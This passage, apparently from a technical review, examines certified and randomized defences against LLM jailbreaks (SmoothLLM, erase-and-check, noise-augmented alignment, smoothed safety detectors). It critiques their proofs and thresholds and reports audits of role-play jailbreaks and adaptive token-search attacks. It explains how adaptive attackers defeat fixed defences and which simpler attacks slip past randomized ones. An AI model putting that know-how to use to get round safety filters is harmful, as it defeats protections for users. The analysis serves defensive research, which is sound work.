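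Taken literally, the premise is very strong, because it requires every block of the same length that differs in at least k characters to fail as an attack. If GCG finds two quite different blocks of the same length that both jailbreak the model on the same request, neither is k-unstable unless k exceeds the number of characters in which they differ.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the premise on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B with attacks from GCG and PAIR. Success fell roughly exponentially as they changed more characters, but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama-2-7B with scattered changes, the fitted curve was

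success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 1.3% of attacks survive however many characters change. For continuous patches, the curve falls more slowly and levels off at about 4.3%.

They therefore replaced the premise with a probabilistic one. An attack is (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε when at least k of its characters have changed. If the whole prompt has m characters, the attack has m_S, and the defence changes M, then

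α ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k to the smaller of M and m_S

The sum is the chance that at least k of the M changes fall within the attack. It leaves out the small chance that a random character matches the one it replaces. Setting ε = 0 recovers the original premise.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt has 240 characters, the attack takes up 100 of them, and the defence changes 24. At least eight of the changes fall within the attack 86% of the time. With k = 8 and ε = 0.05, α is therefore at least 0.82, and the defence succeeds with probability 0.96 when it uses five copies. Changing a continuous patch of characters could not meet the same ε, because the fitted curve shows attack success falling to 5% only after 28 changes, and the defence makes 24.

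The new premise is more realistic, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε by averaging over many attacks, whereas the binomial formula needs the success rate of the particular attack that the model faces. Suppose 90% of attacks fail on every noisy copy and 10% succeed on every one. The average failure rate is 0.9, so with five copies the formula gives a 0.99 probability of stopping an attack. The defence would actually stop only 90% of the attacks, and extra copies would not help.

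The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. An attacker who searches for text that still works after character changes could raise ε above any value measured on earlier attacks. A certified radius in Cohen and colleagues' sense holds even if the attacker adapts.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check in 2023 to defend against attacks that add tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defence makes shortened versions of the prompt by removing the last token, the last two, and so on, up to a maximum of d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

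If the attacker adds at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence detects the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have detected the request alone. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), Kumar and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 92% and 99% for two different filters. Covering 20 added tokens takes 21 filter runs and no random sampling.

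Chen and colleagues treat erase-and-check as smoothing with an extremely low threshold, since the defence blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version of it. This makes false alarms more likely, because the filter could wrongly flag any of the shortened versions of a harmless prompt. The rule also ignores endings that change a prompt's meaning. A harmful request followed by "do not answer this" may be harmless as a whole, but the defence must block it if the filter flags the request alone.

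### An audit with rephrased requests

Pratap and colleagues tested these premises in August 2026 with jailbreaks that contain no separable block of attack text. The 100 prompts, collected from more than 40 public sources, use role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and read like ordinary language. Changing a few characters doesn't alter the meaning of a scenario, and removing the end of a prompt doesn't leave a plain harmful request for a filter to recognise.

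The audit covered six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters changed. The audit also tested two related defences, neither of which has a certificate for jailbreaks. Self-denoised smoothing masks 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and votes over seven copies. Semantic smoothing votes over seven paraphrases, summaries or similar rewrites. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

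| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

No defence gave consistent protection. Even with no defence, four of the models refused every prompt, so the evidence comes mainly from Granite and Phi-4. Rewriting defences failed because the harmful intent lies in a prompt's meaning. A faithful paraphrase preserves that intent, and a model that fills the gaps in a role-play prompt tends to restore the role-play.

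Pratap and colleagues also conclude that a defence can do harm, citing the rise from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. They suggest that the character noise disrupts the wording that the model learned to refuse. The rise has a p-value of about 0.03, but the audit included 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so we would expect one or two results like this by chance.

The erase-and-check column is another reason for caution. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make an attack succeed, yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%. Either replies varied between runs or the set-up differed in some other way, and either could also explain much of the change in Phi-4. The attack success rate under erase-and-check was also the same whether the defence removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. Pratap and colleagues take this as a sign that no part of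 the prompt contains the attack. But they also count 91 jailbreaks among records where every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe. If "unsafe" was the filter's verdict, the defence should have blocked them.

### Noise-augmented alignment

Smoothing works better if the model can still recognise a harmful request in a noisy prompt. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to do this. Their defence leaves the system prompt and chat formatting intact, keeps a random subset of the user's tokens, and stops the model from attending to the rest. It therefore needs no blank symbol, and the remaining tokens keep their positions. Fine-tuning trains the model on these masked prompts to give the correct safety label or refusal. At test time, the defence takes a vote over many random subsets.

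With 70% of the tokens kept, Cheng and colleagues report that GCG's success fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that the average certified radius was 14.6 tokens. The radius can't be correct. Let r be the chance that a random subset contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2r

but the proof establishes the guarantee only for

p_A − p_B > 2 − 2r

When one token is changed and 70% are kept, r is 0.3, so the proved condition requires a margin above 1.4, but the margin between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The condition is the same as the masking bound for a majority vote, which can't certify any change unless the noise hides more than half of the text. Even when only 30% of the tokens are kept, it certifies at most one change, compared with a reported average of 22.5.

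The theorem's weaker condition doesn't explain the figures either. With 100,000 samples and 70% of the tokens kept, even a unanimous vote would satisfy that condition for at most seven changes.

The attack results don't depend on the proof, and training on incomplete prompts may well make the vote more accurate. But Cheng and colleagues don't describe any attack optimised against the vote itself. They also give the model's accuracy on harmless questions as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, apparently for the same setting and test, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness.

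### Certificates for a safety detector

The bound behind Chen and colleagues' certificates is sound, but the certificates depend on unusual conditions. The detector is an ordinary language model instructed to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe", and to choose "Safe" when a prompt is unclear. The defence makes noisy copies of the prompt by masking or replacing 10% of its tokens at random. A diffusion language model then repairs each copy before the detector classifies it. The repair counts as part of the classifier, so the proof still applies.

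They tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with a million noisy copies of each. For every request, they computed a lower bound on p_A at 99% confidence. The radius is measured in replaced tokens, or in replaced characters when the noise acts on characters, as in SmoothLLM. It doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

| Average certified radius | GPT-4o detector | Llama-3-8B detector | Llama-2-7B detector | Vicuna-7B detector |
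|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking noise (tokens) | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Substitution noise (tokens) | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Character noise (characters) | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

The smoothed detector flags a prompt if at least 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. Chen and colleagues derived this threshold from harmless prompts in MT-Bench, a set of general questions. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the true share of flagged copies is below 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 0.0046%, with 99% confidence. They used the same prompts to choose the threshold, so they have no independent measure of how often the smoothed detector would flag harmless requests.

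Applying the threshold also takes a lot of computation. If the true share of flagged copies is right at the threshold, an operator needs about 100,000 noisy copies of every incoming prompt to have a 99% chance of seeing even one flagged copy. Chen and colleagues' certification runs took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

A higher threshold would be more practical but would remove the guarantee. They recalculated the radii for six representative configurations, combining masking and substitution noise with detectors based on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o. The second column follows from the masking bound with a million copies, since at a masking rate of 10%, d changes leave at most 0.1ᵈ of the vote.

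| Threshold | Largest possible radius with masking | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 4 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, even a perfect detector could not be certified against one changed token under this masking noise. A majority vote, which has a threshold of 0.5, would fall even further short of certification. More noise would raise the limit on what can be certified, but it would soon make a short request unrecognisable. For the Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius under masking fell from 1.82 to 0.94 as the noise rate rose from 10% to 50%.

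The radii were larger when Chen and colleagues considered attacks confined to the end of the prompt. They added 20 repetitions of a padding string and applied 25% noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With the Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for substitution. The masking figure is close to seven, the largest radius the threshold allows at this noise rate. The radius counts replacements within the padded region, so it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who adds six tokens.

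At a noise rate of 100%, the radius becomes infinite because the detector receives none of the user's text after the first ten tokens. An attacker's additions then have no effect, but neither does a legitimate ending that makes the request harmless.

### A limit set by meaning

As with film reviews, changing a few words can reverse the correct answer, so a very large certified radius is not always desirable. The request "Help me steal a bike and forge a receipt" is still harmful if only "steal" becomes "buy" or only "forge" becomes "print", but making both replacements renders it harmless. A correct detector must change its verdict after both replacements, so it can't be certified for two word changes on this request.

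Chen and colleagues state this as a general bound. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make the request harmless. For a detector that is always right,

R ≤ K − 1

If removing two words is enough, the largest possible radius is 1. They estimated K for each of the 50 AdvBench requests, and the average of K − 1 was 2.12. GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 is therefore close to the maximum for a correct detector on these short requests. The estimate depends on their own judgement, which they did not check against independent annotations.

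A detector that makes mistakes can have a certified radius above the bound. When GPT-4o replaced the diffusion model for repairing masked text, the average radius for the Llama-3-8B detector rose from 1.82 to 2.76. GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context after the critical words are gone. The detector may then flag prompts that are no longer harmful, and this counts as robustness in the certificate.

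The noise imposes a limit of its own. At noise rate b, all K critical tokens are hit at once with probability bᴷ. If the detector never flags such a copy, then

p_A ≤ 1 − bᴷ

For K = 2 and b = 0.25, p_A is at most 0.9375. The masking bound then gives no guarantee for two changes, so its limit is also K − 1.

To see how the limits grow with length, Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times. An attacker must then alter every repetition, so the average bound from meaning rose from 2.12 to 14.60. The certified radius for the Llama-3-8B detector rose less, to 6.84 with masking and 6.62 with substitution at 25% noise. They attribute the growing gap to noise increasingly removing the information needed to recognise the request. But bᴷ shrinks as the number of repetitions, K, grows, so this loss becomes less likely. The threshold is a better explanation, because even a unanimous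 vote under this masking noise can't certify more than seven changes.

### Attacks on fixed and randomized defences

Chen and colleagues also attacked defended chatbots, using their gradient-free search to add 20 tokens to each request. The search runs every candidate through the complete defended system and ensures that the chatbot receives exactly the tokens the search selected. When the received tokens were allowed to differ from those selected, the attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B with a perplexity filter fell from 88.0% to 9.3%.

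The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that Vicuna-7B refused. In the second column, the attacker optimised the added tokens on the undefended chatbot. In the third, an adaptive attacker optimised them against the defence. The last column shows an older attack that puts five example conversations in the prompt and needs no optimisation.

| Defence | Attack optimised on undefended chatbot (% refused) | Adaptive attack (% refused) | Example conversations (% refused) |
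|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Perplexity filter | 98 | 0 | 66 |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 96 | 0 | 82 |
| Reminder to answer safely | 86 | 0 | 50 |
| Optimised safety tokens | 86 | 0 | 82 |
| Substitution noise and repair | 92 | 82 | 16 |
| Masking noise and repair | 86 | 86 | 30 |
| SmoothLLM | – | 62 | – |

The four defences without randomness looked strong until the attacker took them into account. Refusal rates then fell to zero on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and to between 0% and 2% on Llama-2-7B. With the randomized defences, the same three models still refused 62% to 88% of the requests.

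These figures may be higher because the search failed rather than because the defences are robust. The attack improves its text by comparing the losses of many candidates, but random noise changes the loss every time. A poor candidate can score well because the noise happened to leave its useful tokens intact. At a noise rate of 25%, only about 0.3% of noisy copies keep all 20 added tokens.

An attacker can average the loss over many noisy copies, but this takes much more computation. Suppose a swap lowers the average loss by 0.05, and the noise gives individual losses a standard deviation of 1. The attacker would need about 800 copies of each version of the text just to bring the standard error of the comparison down to 0.05. Chen and colleagues report that their attack did not converge reliably against strongly randomized defences within 1,000 steps.

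A short instruction not to answer, found by hand, also made the masked detector label a harmful request safe. So 20 added tokens can easily change the detector's verdict, although the search often missed such text. This doesn't show that a chatbot would give a harmful reply, since the request may really be harmless once it includes an instruction not to answer.

The example conversations provide more direct evidence. Vicuna-7B refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, but only 16% with substitution noise and 30% with masking. With the same defences, it had refused 82% and 86% under the adaptive token attack. The prompts are much longer than 20 added tokens, so these results don't measure the exact robustness to short additions. They do show that a defended model can have a high refusal rate against a token search and still be seriously vulnerable to a simpler attack.

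The attack tests counted a chatbot's refusals using a list of ten refusal phrases, so the refusal rates don't measure how harmful the other replies were. Chen and colleagues' certificates can't provide a lower bound for these rates, because they apply to a safety detector with a very low threshold, not to a chatbot's refusals.
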